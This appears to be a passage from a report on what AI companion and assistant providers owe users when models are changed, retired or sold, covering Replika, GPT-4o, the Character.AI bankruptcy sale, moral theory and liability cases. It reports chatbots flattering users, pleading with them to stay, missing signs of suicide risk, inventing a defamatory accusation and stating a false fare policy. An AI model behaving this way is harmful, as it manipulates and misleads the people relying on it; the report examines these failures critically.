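Companion apps had changed in similar ways earlier. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play, which many users had made part of their relationship with their companion. The companions kept their names and appearance, but users called them "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized", as Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) report in *"Death" of a Chatbot*. The following month the company restored the feature for users who had joined before February.

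De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that these users mourned more when they believed the companion was no longer the same one. According to Keeman and Keeman's summary, users also reported more satisfaction with their Replika than with most of their human relationships, including close friendships. About 37% described it as a partner. When the company removed a feature, these users experienced it as a change to someone important to them.

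Soulmate, another companion app, shut down later in 2023. Jaime Banks collected users' accounts of the closure in *Deletion, departure, death* (2024). Some described it as the end of a piece of software, others as a breakup or a death. According to Lai's summary of the findings, people who thought their companion could be moved tried to recreate it on another service, while those who thought it belonged to Soulmate grieved for someone they could not bring back.

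Exporting data would help users who think of their companion as a story or a set of traits much more than those who believe it *was* the Soulmate version. A file of conversations and a description of the character may be enough for the first group to rebuild the companion, but the second will probably see the copy as an imitation.

The Replika change may have been harder to accept than Soulmate's closure in one respect, because users could still open the app every day and find a companion that looked the same but behaved differently. Psychologists call this an ambiguous loss, because the person or thing is neither fully present nor fully gone. GPT-4o's users had a similar experience in September 2025, when the model's name stayed in the menu but another model sometimes answered.

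### The sale of Character.AI

A provider can also transfer the whole relationship to another company. The companion platform Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and sought a buyer under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that it would close the platform if no suitable buyer appeared. It said its privacy policy still protected their information and reminded them that they could export their data or delete their accounts.

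The Character.AI assets for sale included users' private conversations. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft contract left out all nine conditions state attorneys general had set for handling user data. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the $10 million contract the company then signed with Smirks and Pangs Acquisition. The contract required a court order that would let the chats move without anyone's further consent and protect the buyer from liability for earlier conversations. Character.AI's promises in the contract about privacy and age checks were to lapse once the sale closed, and the buyer made no commitments on privacy or safety after that.

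On 24 November, attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale, which they said would cover more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports their claim that the data included sexual conversations, confessions to chatbots playing therapists, and risk scores the company had given to some users. Constantin's *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026) reports their argument that Character.AI had promised never to sell personal information.

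Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives the cash part as $24.7 million. Disney won a separate licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. As of 5 December, the court had not approved either deal and had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

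Character.AI denies it is selling data to a data buyer. It says the chats are moving so that people can keep their accounts, characters and histories, and that no accounts of users under 18 will go to the buyer. The move benefits adults who want to continue, and excluding minors addresses one of the states' main concerns. But the exclusion will protect only minors the company has identified, and not necessarily a 15-year-old who registered as an adult.

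If a bankrupt company's privacy policy forbids it to transfer personal information, US bankruptcy law allows the information to be sold only if the sale is consistent with the policy, or if the court appoints an independent privacy ombudsman and approves the sale after a hearing. Privacy policies often make an exception for the sale of a whole business, so this protection can depend heavily on the policy's exact wording. The law firm Spencer Fane says in *The New Distressed Asset* that a bankruptcy sale may not override European or Californian privacy law. Phillips, a law scholar, warns in *The Ticker Tape* that companies could later sell or license such data again.

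In the meantime, users can only delete their accounts and lose their characters, or stay and let a company they did not choose take over their conversations. Exporting their data gives them a copy but doesn't remove the original from the sale. Even if every chat is transferred safely, the new owner will be able to change the characters and the models behind them.

### When the familiar model is unsafe

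Users' wish for stability can conflict with their safety. If GPT-4o was as poor at recognising a teenager's distress as Keeman and Keeman's test suggests, keeping it unchanged would have put some of the people most attached to it at risk. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o. One of its employees wrote on X that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model" and that they hoped it would die soon.

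But the scores for avoiding unsafe advice show that a newer model is not necessarily safer in every way. Replacing a model can also harm someone in a bad period who suddenly finds their usual source of support unfamiliar. The provider knows more than users do about how often a model fails in tests, but less about what they use it for. Wu argues that companies should therefore collect evidence from users before major changes, not only respond to complaints afterwards.

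Routing sensitive conversations to a safer model is a compromise that leaves most chats unchanged and switches models only where a mistake could be most serious. But it also breaks continuity when the user is likely to mind most, since they may have chosen GPT-4o specifically for difficult conversations. A visible message would tell them why the assistant had changed, though it might also feel like a rejection.

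The reason for a change should affect how quickly the provider makes it. When OpenAI found that its April 2025 update was encouraging impulsive behaviour, waiting two weeks to withdraw it would have been hard to defend. A company that wants to retire a model because it is expensive to run can usually wait. Providers often have both safety and cost reasons for a change, and can be tempted to mention only safety. They could make safety harder to use as an excuse by publishing the test results that led to an urgent change.

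### Notice, continued access and preserved models

Notice lets people export their conversations, finish projects and try the replacement while the old model is still there for comparison. Fifteen days may be enough for someone who uses ChatGPT for spreadsheets, but it is short for someone who has built a business around one model or talks to it every night. Notice also doesn't let people keep the model, which is what they most wanted. Posting under #Keep4o peaked around the February retirement, which OpenAI had announced in advance, rather than in August, when it removed the model suddenly. However, the February change was final, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the notice helped.

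Continued access helps more, and OpenAI provided it for about six months after the first protest. It costs money because the company has to keep computers available for a model that fewer and fewer people use, and keep fixing the model's safety problems. A fixed period of overlap, perhaps at a higher price, seems reasonable for a model that is merely old, but it would be a poor solution for one that regularly misses signs of suicide risk.

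A company can also preserve a model's weights without offering the model to anyone. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Storing weights is far cheaper than running a model, and a retired model could be brought back if its weights are kept. Users get no immediate benefit, and the commitment may offer little protection if the company goes bankrupt.

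Releasing the weights publicly would give users the most control. About 4% of the posts in Wu's study that made demands asked for open weights or another form of long-term preservation. Users who could run the model would no longer depend on the company, but the company could no longer correct or withdraw it. These users would also need to recreate the memory software and system instructions to get back something like the chatbot they knew.

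### Designing an ending

Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied how people cope when a relationship with a chatbot ends. They collected posts from five Reddit communities about AI companions and removed deleted and empty ones, leaving 307,717. In a random sample of 500, one in ten discussed an ending or a major disruption. The researchers used a language model to find more such posts and then analysed them by hand.

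People who saw their companion as very human tended to describe more intense grief. Those who thought a change was reversible could get stuck repeatedly trying to fix the companion. Replika's advice to keep chatting after an update could encourage these attempts. So could a promise to preserve a model's weights, if users took it to mean the model would return.

People who ended their relationship with a chatbot themselves seemed to find more closure. But they were probably readier to leave, so this doesn't show that letting users choose the ending would help everyone. Posts on Reddit also overrepresent people who want to discuss the loss.

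The researchers propose four principles for companion apps. The ending should be clear, the app should help users rebuild their lives rather than dwell on the loss, role-play should be openly fictional, and the skills users practise should help them with other people. One of their prototypes is a cloud-shaped companion with a limited lifespan that the user knows about from the start. They offer these designs as starting points for discussion, so there is no evidence yet that such an ending causes less distress.

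A planned ending could have reduced some of the confusion around Replika and GPT-4o. But a company that earns money from renewals has little reason to sell a companion with an expiry date. The farewell could also mislead people. A persona that said it was frightened of disappearing would exploit the same false belief as a chatbot that says it was lonely. The company could instead explain the decision in its own name and let the chatbot help users review their conversations, save what they want and think about who else they might talk to.

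### China's rules on leaving and closing

China's rules for services that offer continuing emotional interaction, which took effect on 15 July 2026, turn some of these ideas into legal duties. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that providers must offer easy ways to leave, such as a button, voice command or keyword. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and not prolong the conversation to keep them there. A companion app that answered "gtg" with "You're leaving already?" would probably break this rule.

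Users must also be able to copy and delete their chat histories. A provider may share those histories with third parties only if the user explicitly consents or the law allows it. Character.AI's November contract, by contrast, depended on moving chats without asking users again.

A Chinese provider that closes its service must tell users in advance or, if that is impossible, publish a notice promptly. Latham & Watkins' summary gives no minimum notice period. The duty applies when the provider ends the whole service, so it would have covered a closure like Soulmate's but not OpenAI's retirement of one model within ChatGPT. The rules also exclude work assistants and question-answering services that don't offer continuing emotional interaction. The woman's assistant might therefore be excluded, even though she told it about losing her job. Even if the rules did cover it, the duty would not require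 her provider to warn her before changing the model.

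## Who is morally responsible for the trust

A provider may have a moral duty to warn the woman before it changes her assistant's model, even if it has no legal duty to do so. The case for this moral duty starts with how the provider created her expectations. It built an assistant that remembers her bad news and asks how she is, and people treated this way tend to expect it to continue.

### The argument from invited trust

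The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. The provider knowingly leads users to expect care or constancy from its chatbot.
2. The provider benefits from this expectation.
3. Users foreseeably act on the expectation, and some will suffer significant losses if it proves false.
4. Anyone who knowingly encourages an expectation, benefits from it and can foresee that others will act on it owes them care about the losses that follow.
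5. The provider therefore owes its users care about those losses.

The word "care" in the first premise could refer to feelings or to conduct. If the woman believes that her assistant worries about her, the objection to encouraging that belief is that it is false. The argument concerns the conduct she expects. She may expect the assistant to keep her confidences, advise her honestly and still know about her job next week. The provider can meet or disappoint those expectations whether or not software can feel anything.

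A user might stop writing down the dates for her benefit claim because the assistant keeps track of them. If the provider then wipes its memory and she misses a date, she could lose a month's payment.

The first premise is truer of some providers than others. OpenAI warned of over-reliance on memory in 2024, so it could hardly say later that it had not foreseen this. Mistral AI told users that its assistant's memory was not a friend, which invites less trust. A warm manner can create attachment without memory, so a provider could also invite this kind of trust without storing anything.

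The fourth premise is a moral claim, and needs a defence of its own.

### Scanlon's four principles

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an act is wrong if it would break any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for living together. To test a principle, we compare the burden it puts on some people with the burden that others would bear without it.

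Scanlon applies this test to the expectations we create in each other. Liberman (2020) describes an example in which two strangers from different societies stand on opposite sides of a river, and each one's hunting weapon has landed on the other's side. They agree to exchange the weapons, although they share no custom of promising. Scanlon concludes that our duties regarding the expectations we create don't depend on such customs. This makes the theory useful for chatbots, because few customs for dealing with them have had time to form.

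In *Promises, Promises*, Keating (2013) quotes four principles in full and applies them to investment managers. The principle on manipulation forbids getting people to do something by leading them to expect a return you don't intend to give, when you can foresee that they will lose significantly by it. A company would break this principle if it decided to close its companion app in March and then sold yearly subscriptions to a companion that will "always be there".

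A person can break the principle of due care without any bad intention. The principle tells us to take care not to lead others into "reasonable but false expectations" about what we will do, when we have reason to believe they would lose significantly by relying on those expectations. A marketing department that advertised a chatbot's memory as perfect without asking the engineers would break this principle if parents stopped keeping their own record of a child's medication.

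Under the principle of loss prevention, someone who intentionally or negligently leads people to expect an action must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss that failing to act would cause them. Keating points out that this principle is neutral between warning people, doing what they expected and compensating them. The woman's provider could keep her notes, warn her in time to copy out the dates, or pay for the month she missed.

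Pomona College's course notes *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) explain that only Scanlon's fourth principle, fidelity, requires people to do what they led others to expect. It covers promises and similar assurances, in which one person deliberately assures another, who wants the assurance, that they will do something, and each understands what the other is doing. The first person must then do it unless the second agrees otherwise or there is a special justification. This duty holds even if the second person did not change their plans because of the assurance. In one of Scanlon's examples, a man asks for a promise that an embarrassing story will stay secret, though he would have behaved the same way without it.

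Suppose the woman asked the provider, and it assured her in its own name that it would keep her notes until the end of the year. A warning in June that it would delete them in July would then not be enough. But most of what users expect from chatbots is based on much less than an assurance like this. A friendly question on Thursday isn't a promise, and the provider doesn't know what assurance this woman wants.

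Even deliberate reassurance may not create an obligation. Lewinsohn (2021), in *Limited Assurance*, imagines a student, Jacob, whose father fears he will join the army. Jacob reassures him, without promising to stay out, by explaining that he objects to the war, has bad shins and plans to go to university with the love of his life. Later the relationship ends, his other reasons no longer apply and he prepares to enlist. Lewinsohn argues that Jacob does not owe it to his father to stay at home, although his reassurance seems to meet all of Scanlon's conditions for an obligation of fidelity.

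If Lewinsohn is right, a company that reassures users by explaining why it has no plans to retire a model is still free to change its mind. But it would have to help people who had reasonably built their work around the model, because the duty to prevent loss applies even without a promise.

Critics have also accused Scanlon of arguing in a circle. If I promise to mow your lawn, you expect me to do it because I am obliged to, but on this theory I am obliged to only because you expect it. Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, defends Scanlon against this charge but argues that the theory wrongly implies that some people can't make binding promises. The argument from invited trust need not be circular, since users come to expect things from a chatbot because of how it behaves, usually without thinking about what its provider owes them.

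The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) discusses a friend who has broken so many promises that nobody believes the next one. If promises bind only because of the expectations they create, he seems to have no obligation to keep it, and the same would seem true of a company that nobody believed any more. In practice this loophole is small, because many people who distrust AI companies still trust the chatbots.

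The principles of due care and loss prevention apply whether or not the provider benefits, so a charity that gave away a companion chatbot would also owe its users care. The second premise matters more for how much we can ask of a provider. *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises* (Thomsen, 2011) explains that Scanlon thinks fidelity is not too burdensome because anyone can avoid the obligation by adding "but I may change my mind". A company that earns $20 a month from a user's confidence in its product can easily afford to give a similar warning.

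A provider can also misuse disclaimers to avoid responsibility. It might reserve the right in its terms to change everything while its persona keeps telling users that it will always be there. A disclaimer should count only if it changes what users expect, and few will revise their expectations because of a clause they have never read.

### A user who knows it is a machine

Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman, set up ChatGPT to act as her boyfriend and called him Leo. She said, "I don't actually believe he's real", but added that his effects on her life were real. Her disbelief doesn't by itself show that nobody misled her, or that OpenAI owes her no more than it owes someone who uses ChatGPT to work on a spreadsheet.

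In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), Voinea, Register and colleagues use Ayrin's case to argue that chatbots are fictional characters. They draw on the philosopher Kendall Walton, who compared fiction to children's games of make-believe. In a game of doctors, a cup can serve as a stethoscope, though the children know it is a cup. A novel's text directs our imagination in much the same way, and so does a chatbot's. Just as we can be frightened by a snake in a film without believing it is in the room, Ayrin can love Leo without believing he exists.

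This explains why knowing the truth about a chatbot doesn't stop people from acting on what it seems to be. It also means Ayrin can hardly complain that OpenAI tricked her into thinking Leo had feelings. But she could still expect the chatbot to remember what she told it and to behave next week roughly as it did this week. Similarly, readers of a serialised novel know that the hero is invented, but they still expect the publisher to send the instalments they have paid for.

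Knowledge about the provider is what would weaken her claim. OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o once, so people who returned to it knew that the company could do so again. If they then built a business around the model, they took on more of the risk themselves.

Voinea and colleagues add that companies make the fiction "leaky". A novel has chapters and an end, but a chatbot is available at any hour, in a window that looks like the one people use to message friends. It remembers users, keeps the same character and may say it missed them. Most users can probably keep the story separate from their lives, but children, teenagers and people with insecure attachment styles may find this harder. A company that chose these features for commercial reasons cannot put all the blame on users who got confused.

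The account suits Leo better than it suits a general-purpose assistant. When the woman asks the assistant for the deadline for her benefit claim, she isn't playing a game in which whatever date it gives counts as true. If the date is wrong, calling the assistant a character would not excuse the error.

### A provider that did not foresee the attachment

Voinea and colleagues take their title from *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, Goethe's 1774 novel, whose hero kills himself. Reports of suicides among young men followed its publication. Goethe wrote every word, but he couldn't alter the copies already sold or watch how people read them. Online game makers have more power after release. Riot Games, for example, tracks abusive behaviour in *League of Legends* and intervenes automatically.

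A chatbot company writes less of the final story than a novelist or a game studio does, because each user helps to create it, but Voinea and colleagues argue that this does not make it the least responsible of the three. On the account they adopt, people are responsible for harm from what they make if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen it and taken steps to reduce it. Chatbot companies can monitor conversations, notice when the same kind of harm recurs and change the system for everyone, so they have more opportunity to foresee and prevent harm than a novelist such as Goethe had.

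By this standard, a provider that should have foreseen the attachment cannot excuse itself by saying that it didn't. Joseph Weizenbaum could reasonably be surprised in the 1960s when his secretary wanted to talk to ELIZA in private. But a company that launches a warm assistant with a memory in 2026 has had decades of warning, so it can be confident that some users will become attached, even if it can't tell which ones.

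Before it launches a new persona, a provider could also ask its users what they expect. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues asked 432 American adults similar questions about the care, hierarchy and other norms they expect in seven kinds of relationship, such as teacher and student or supervisor and assistant.

Some attachments would be hard to foresee. Suppose a small firm releases a recipe bot with no memory and no persona, and a widower starts talking to it every evening. The firm wasn't careless, so even loss prevention doesn't apply, since that covers only expectations created intentionally or negligently. The position changes once the firm learns about him, because it then knows that closing the bot overnight could hurt someone, and sending an email in advance would take almost no effort.

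Relying so heavily on monitoring raises two problems. First, the woman expects her conversations to stay private, and a provider that tries to protect her by searching them for signs of attachment may violate that expectation. Second, if companies were responsible only for what their monitoring revealed, they could reduce their responsibility by not monitoring. Voinea and colleagues avoid the second problem by holding companies responsible for what a prudent person would anticipate, whatever data the companies collect, but they say less about the first.

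### A harmful model that must be withdrawn

Suppose a provider finds that a popular model sometimes encourages suicidal users. The argument from invited trust allows the provider to withdraw the model, because it concludes only that the provider owes users care about their losses. A duty to keep the model unchanged would seem to require the provider to keep offering a dangerous product. Where the provider has made an explicit promise, Scanlon allows special justifications for breaking it, and Lewinsohn lists emergencies among them.

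Voinea and colleagues go further and argue that care can require a company to withdraw its chatbot. If grave harms keep recurring after serious efforts to prevent them, the company has to ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable given the benefits, the safer alternatives and its own interest in keeping people engaged. Sometimes it will have to restrict the chatbot to controlled settings or take it off the market.

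A provider that withdraws a model for a good reason still has obligations to the people who depended on it. A manufacturer that recalls a wheelchair because its brakes fail still has to consider how the owner will get to work. The provider should keep users' notes available and direct people in distress to human help. It owes them more if it made the withdrawal necessary by releasing the model without proper tests.

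Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, in *The Code That Binds Us* (2024), reach a similar duty through a different argument. They ask what makes relationships between people appropriate, and find four values in the ethical traditions they review. A relationship should benefit the people in it, leave them room to grow into the people they want to be (flourishing), respect their capacity to govern themselves (autonomy), and involve a commitment to meeting each other's needs (care). They then look for ways relationships with AI assistants could violate each value.

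An assistant can violate the value of benefit by giving dangerous advice, flourishing by agreeing with its user so constantly that she never reconsiders anything, and autonomy by exploiting her emotional dependence. It can threaten care when people depend on it materially and its developer has made no matching commitment to them. For example, a visually impaired person might turn down a public programme that helps people get around cities because an AI assistant already does this. If the developer then drops that feature, the user may have neither the assistant's help nor the programme's.

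Manzini and colleagues argue that a user's relationship with a chatbot always includes a third party, the developer, which can make decisions that seriously affect users, who have little influence over it. Doctors and therapists hold similar power over people who need them, which is why their professions impose duties of care. The researchers conclude that developers should take steps to limit the harm when a service ends and should not build products for needs they lack the competence to meet, though they don't claim that AI companies fall under the same rules as doctors and therapists. Five of the six researchers were affiliated with Google, so they were proposing duties for their own industry.

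Dependence alone seems too weak a basis for these duties. A café does not owe a connection to someone who runs a business from its free wifi. The argument from invited trust strengthens that basis, because the provider of a companion encouraged people to depend on it. Manzini and colleagues help explain why the losses can be serious enough to matter, since a person may lose their means of getting around or their main source of company.

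### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody could be held responsible for some of the things learning machines do. We normally hold people responsible for a machine if they know how it will behave and can control it. When a machine keeps learning from experience, its makers and users may be unable to predict its behaviour, even in principle. Matthias thought that blaming either would then be unfair, and that our traditional ideas of responsibility could not fill the gap.

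Chatbots seem to fit this description. Perhaps nobody at a companion company wrote the line "I missed you", and no engineer could have predicted which user would receive it or when.

The main reply is that identifiable people made the design choices behind the line. They decided to reward replies that keep people talking, to describe the persona as affectionate, and to release the product without testing what it says to people who have been away. OpenAI, for example, traced the flattery in its April 2025 update to changes its own staff had made. Voinea and colleagues do not discuss the gap by name, but their account supports this reply. A company can be responsible for a sentence that nobody intended or predicted if the sentence causes a kind of harm that the company could have foreseen and reduced. Similarly, owners who know that their dog bites can be responsible for the next bite even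 if they couldn't predict whom it would bite.

Even when the people who shaped a chatbot's behavior can be identified, it may be hard to blame any one of them. In OpenAI's case, each change looked beneficial when tested alone, so the people behind each one may have acted reasonably. If so, the fault lies in how the company combined the changes and decided to launch them, and it makes more sense to hold the company responsible than to blame one engineer.

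A real gap in responsibility remains where no prudent person could have foreseen the harm. Voinea and colleagues accept that some harms will be like this, arising from an unusual combination of the technology and one person's circumstances. It would be unfair to blame anyone for them. We could still ask the company to pay, without finding anyone at fault, because it profits from taking the risk and can spread the expense across millions of customers.

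### Dividing responsibility among four parties

Suppose the woman uses a recruitment agency's chatbot. The agency runs it on a provider's service, and has named the persona Robin and instructed it to keep clients' spirits up. A separate developer made the model. Robin assures her that she needn't claim benefit until her redundancy pay runs out. This is wrong in her case, and she loses several weeks of payments.

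| Party | What it controls | What it could be responsible for here |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, general tests, information for companies that use the model | Training the model to agree with people too readily, or hiding this weakness |
| Provider | Memory, monitoring, choice of model, limits on personas | Saving her mistaken plan as a fact, or ignoring earlier reports of the error |
| Recruitment agency | Robin's name, tone and instructions, and who meets it | Telling Robin to reassure people who had just lost their jobs, without checking its advice |
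| The woman | What she tells Robin, and whether she checks its answers | Acting on a date she could have looked up |

These shares of responsibility don't have to add up to a fixed total, so if the woman was careless, the agency was no less careless. How much we should expect of her depends on what the others led her to believe. Her failure to check the official rules is easy to excuse if Robin told her that it had checked them, but it would be harder to excuse if the agency had displayed the official deadline beside the chat.

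Contracts between the companies can settle who pays whom, but they can't remove each company's obligations to the woman. The developer also has some influence over the agency, just as Anthropic influences businesses through the limits its constitution sets for them. A developer that sets such limits is responsible for checking whether businesses follow them.

On a companion platform, the persona's creator may be another user, perhaps a teenager who has no way to monitor it. More of the responsibility then falls on the platform, which decides what characters people may publish and which ones to promote. Users who shape their own companions also bear some responsibility. Someone who spends weeks training a character to be jealous has less reason to complain when it acts that way, though the provider is still responsible for how far the jealousy can go.

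### When a persona apologises or promises

The woman tells Robin that its advice has cost her money. Robin replies that it is deeply sorry and promises never to let her down again. The reply may make her feel better, and it is useful if it includes the right deadline, but it does nothing to meet the duties of the companies behind Robin.

Keeping a promise requires some control over whether the promised thing happens. Robin can't stop the provider from deleting Robin's notes or replacing the model, and it can't refund anybody. Unless the memory system saves its apology, Robin may not have access to it in the next session. An apology also normally comes from whoever was responsible and commits them to putting things right. Here companies are responsible, and perhaps nobody at any of them knows that Robin apologized.

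Manzini and colleagues point out that assistants are immune to the sanctions people use on each other, such as anger and loss of respect. If a friend lets the woman down, her disappointment gives the friend a reason to behave better, but her disappointment with Robin won't change how it behaves unless someone who can change Robin learns of it.

The apology could therefore leave her worse off. She may think she has complained and somebody is dealing with the problem, when she has only typed a message into a chat. A promise from a persona can even add to the provider's duties. If the provider lets Robin promise to remind people of their deadlines, the provider leads them to expect reminders and must take care about what happens when none arrive. To meet that duty, it must build the reminders, stop Robin from offering them or warn the people who were relying on them.

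### The case for leaving adults to choose

So far the argument has treated users mainly as people who might get hurt. Many would object that adults don't need permission to spend their evenings with a novel, a dog or a partner who is bad for them, and that they know more about their own lives than a technology company or a philosopher does. An adult who prefers a chatbot may have considered the alternatives and found them worse.

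A user may want a chatbot's company because it isn't human. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge this, and quote a Replika user who liked not having to deal with a partner's family, children or friends. They also cite research in which users reported that AI companions and grief-support chatbots helped their mental health. Voinea and colleagues mention Rosanna Ramos, who turned to chatbots while in an abusive relationship. Telling someone in that situation to seek human company would be insensitive at best.

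Protecting users can also demean them. It often assumes that people who love a chatbot must be deluded, which the fiction account gives us good reason to doubt. Many of the #Keep4o protesters knew what GPT-4o was and asked for the right to choose it. Restrictions on "vulnerable" people can be worse, since they affect lonely, ill or disabled adults who may have the fewest other sources of company. If the woman learned that her assistant had become colder because its provider had classified her as fragile, she might reasonably feel insulted.

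This objection is strong against some of the measures that Voinea and colleagues recommend. They suggest limiting personalisation and memory to reduce attachment, and removing human-like features such as first-person language. Applied to everyone, these measures would deprive many adults of features they value. It is also doubtful that limiting memory would help, because memory had little effect on attachment in the longest randomised trials.

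Manzini and colleagues are more cautious. They look only for minimum standards that a relationship shouldn't violate, and leave people to decide what sort of relationship, if any, they want with an AI. Their appeal to flourishing is still somewhat risky, because a company could use it to decide what kind of personal growth its customers need. But they say that users need not want to improve themselves, and they warn against assistants that make paternalistic decisions for users.

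The objection is much weaker against the argument from invited trust. Choosing a companion doesn't mean the woman accepts everything its provider may later do, just as choosing an operation doesn't mean a patient accepts careless surgery. A duty to describe the memory accurately, or to warn her before closing the service, restricts the provider without reducing her freedom.

### How far vulnerability and unequal knowledge justify protection

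Defenders of stronger protection reply that many of these choices are less free than they look. Manzini and colleagues borrow three conditions for valid consent from medical ethics. The person must be capable of consenting, decide voluntarily and have enough information. Children may fail the first. An adult who is so dependent that she can't bear to leave may fail the second, at least when the provider uses that dependence to influence her.

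Almost every user has trouble with the third. The provider knows how often its model fails in tests, how long it expects to keep the model and which changes made people return more often. The woman knows none of this, and she can't reliably find out by asking the assistant. She also agreed to the terms when she wanted help with one letter, before there was any relationship to consent to. Manzini and colleagues suggest that consent may need renewing as a relationship develops, though they worry about overburdening users with requests.

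A provider's greater knowledge supports a duty to inform users and not to exploit their ignorance, but it doesn't give the provider authority to decide for them. Pharmacists know far more about medicines than their customers do, and we expect them to explain the side effects, but their expertise doesn't entitle them to choose which tolerable side effects a customer should accept. Once the woman understands how her assistant works and what its provider might do, she can make a choice that others think unwise.

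Vulnerability can justify doing more than informing users, but it is hard to define. Manzini and colleagues admit that they have no clear account of it and say it often depends on context. The woman was vulnerable in the week she lost her job in March but may not be by the autumn, so a fixed category of vulnerable adults would either leave her out when she needed protection or include her after she no longer did. Temporary measures in a crisis, such as bringing in human help when she seems to be in danger, are easier to defend than lasting limits on what she may use.

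Some limits on a user's relationship with a chatbot don't depend on her own good. A relationship that suits her might lead her to neglect a child, and Manzini and colleagues note that such effects on others can make the relationship inappropriate. The concern here is protecting the child, and it would apply equally if she were neglecting the child for a person or a video game.

The hardest case is an informed adult who keeps returning to a companion chatbot that makes her unhappy. If she asks for a limit on her evening sessions, the provider can enforce it without paternalism because she chose it. The provider has a weaker case for imposing a limit she didn't ask for, but it can still remove the chatbot's pleas for her to stay, since she doesn't need them to choose the companion.

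## Who is legally liable when reliance causes harm

Most legal claims over harm caused by chatbots have so far relied on law much older than chatbots. A user who wants the company to pay for the harm can argue that it carelessly told her something false, supplied a defective product, or deceived consumers or treated them unfairly.

| Route | What the claimant must generally prove | Harm it suits best |
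|---|---|---|
| Negligent misstatement | The company owed her a duty of care and carelessly told her something untrue; she reasonably relied on it and lost by it | Financial loss from a wrong answer |
| Defective product | The chatbot counts as a product, its design or lack of warnings made it unsafe, and this caused the harm | Injury or death |
| Deceptive or unfair practice | The company misled consumers about something that mattered to them, or caused substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid | Misleading claims about safety or about what the chatbot is |

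The details differ between countries and between US states. Regulators can often use the third route themselves, without waiting for a customer to sue.

### A false statement about a fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. While looking for a flight to Toronto, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the reduction.

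In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found all five elements of negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling them a service. Its chatbot gave a misleading answer, as an airline employee had admitted. The airline was negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt's reliance was reasonable because customers have no reason to know that one part of a company's website is more accurate than another. Moffatt lost money because they would not have flown at the last minute had they known they would have to pay full price. The tribunal awarded C$650.88, the difference between what they paid and the reduced fares, plus interest and fees.

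Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its agents or representatives told customers, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". A company therefore can't expect to avoid liability by attributing an answer to its chatbot's persona.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* carries little weight as precedent. In an email to other legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Air Canada claimed that its contract terms protected it but never produced them, so the tribunal did not decide whether such terms would protect the airline. A scholar in the email exchange, which Daly (2024) reproduces, asked whether they would survive scrutiny against a consumer.

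Liability is harder to establish for a general-purpose assistant. Air Canada sets its own fares, so customers can fairly expect its website to describe them correctly. Suppose an assistant tells the woman who lost her job that she needn't claim benefit until her redundancy pay runs out. The assistant's provider doesn't run the benefit system and probably warns users that the assistant makes mistakes. She would have to show that it was reasonable to rely on the answer anyway.

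Warnings of this kind helped OpenAI in a defamation case in Georgia. ChatGPT had invented a legal complaint accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) reports that OpenAI pointed to terms of use saying ChatGPT was not fully reliable. The court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024 but ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist who received the answer had seen such warnings and did not believe the accusation. Defamation has different elements from negligent misstatement, but a court could reason similarly about whether a user's reliance was reasonable.

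Continuity might strengthen the woman's claim. If the assistant had her redundancy letter in its memory and told her it had checked the rules for her situation, she would have a better reason to rely on it than if it had given a general answer. But a claim like this requires a false statement and a loss that resulted from it, so it offers little to someone who grieves when a provider replaces a familiar model.

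### What the Garcia order decided

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using the companion platform Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, 2025).

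The companies had asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage, a US court assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. The court therefore did not decide whether Character.AI was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death.

Character Technologies argued that product liability law did not apply because its app was a service. Courts do not usually treat words and ideas as products, so the victim of a crime inspired by a novel can't normally sue the publisher for making a defective book. The court followed an earlier Florida ruling on Lyft's app for drivers and held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it.

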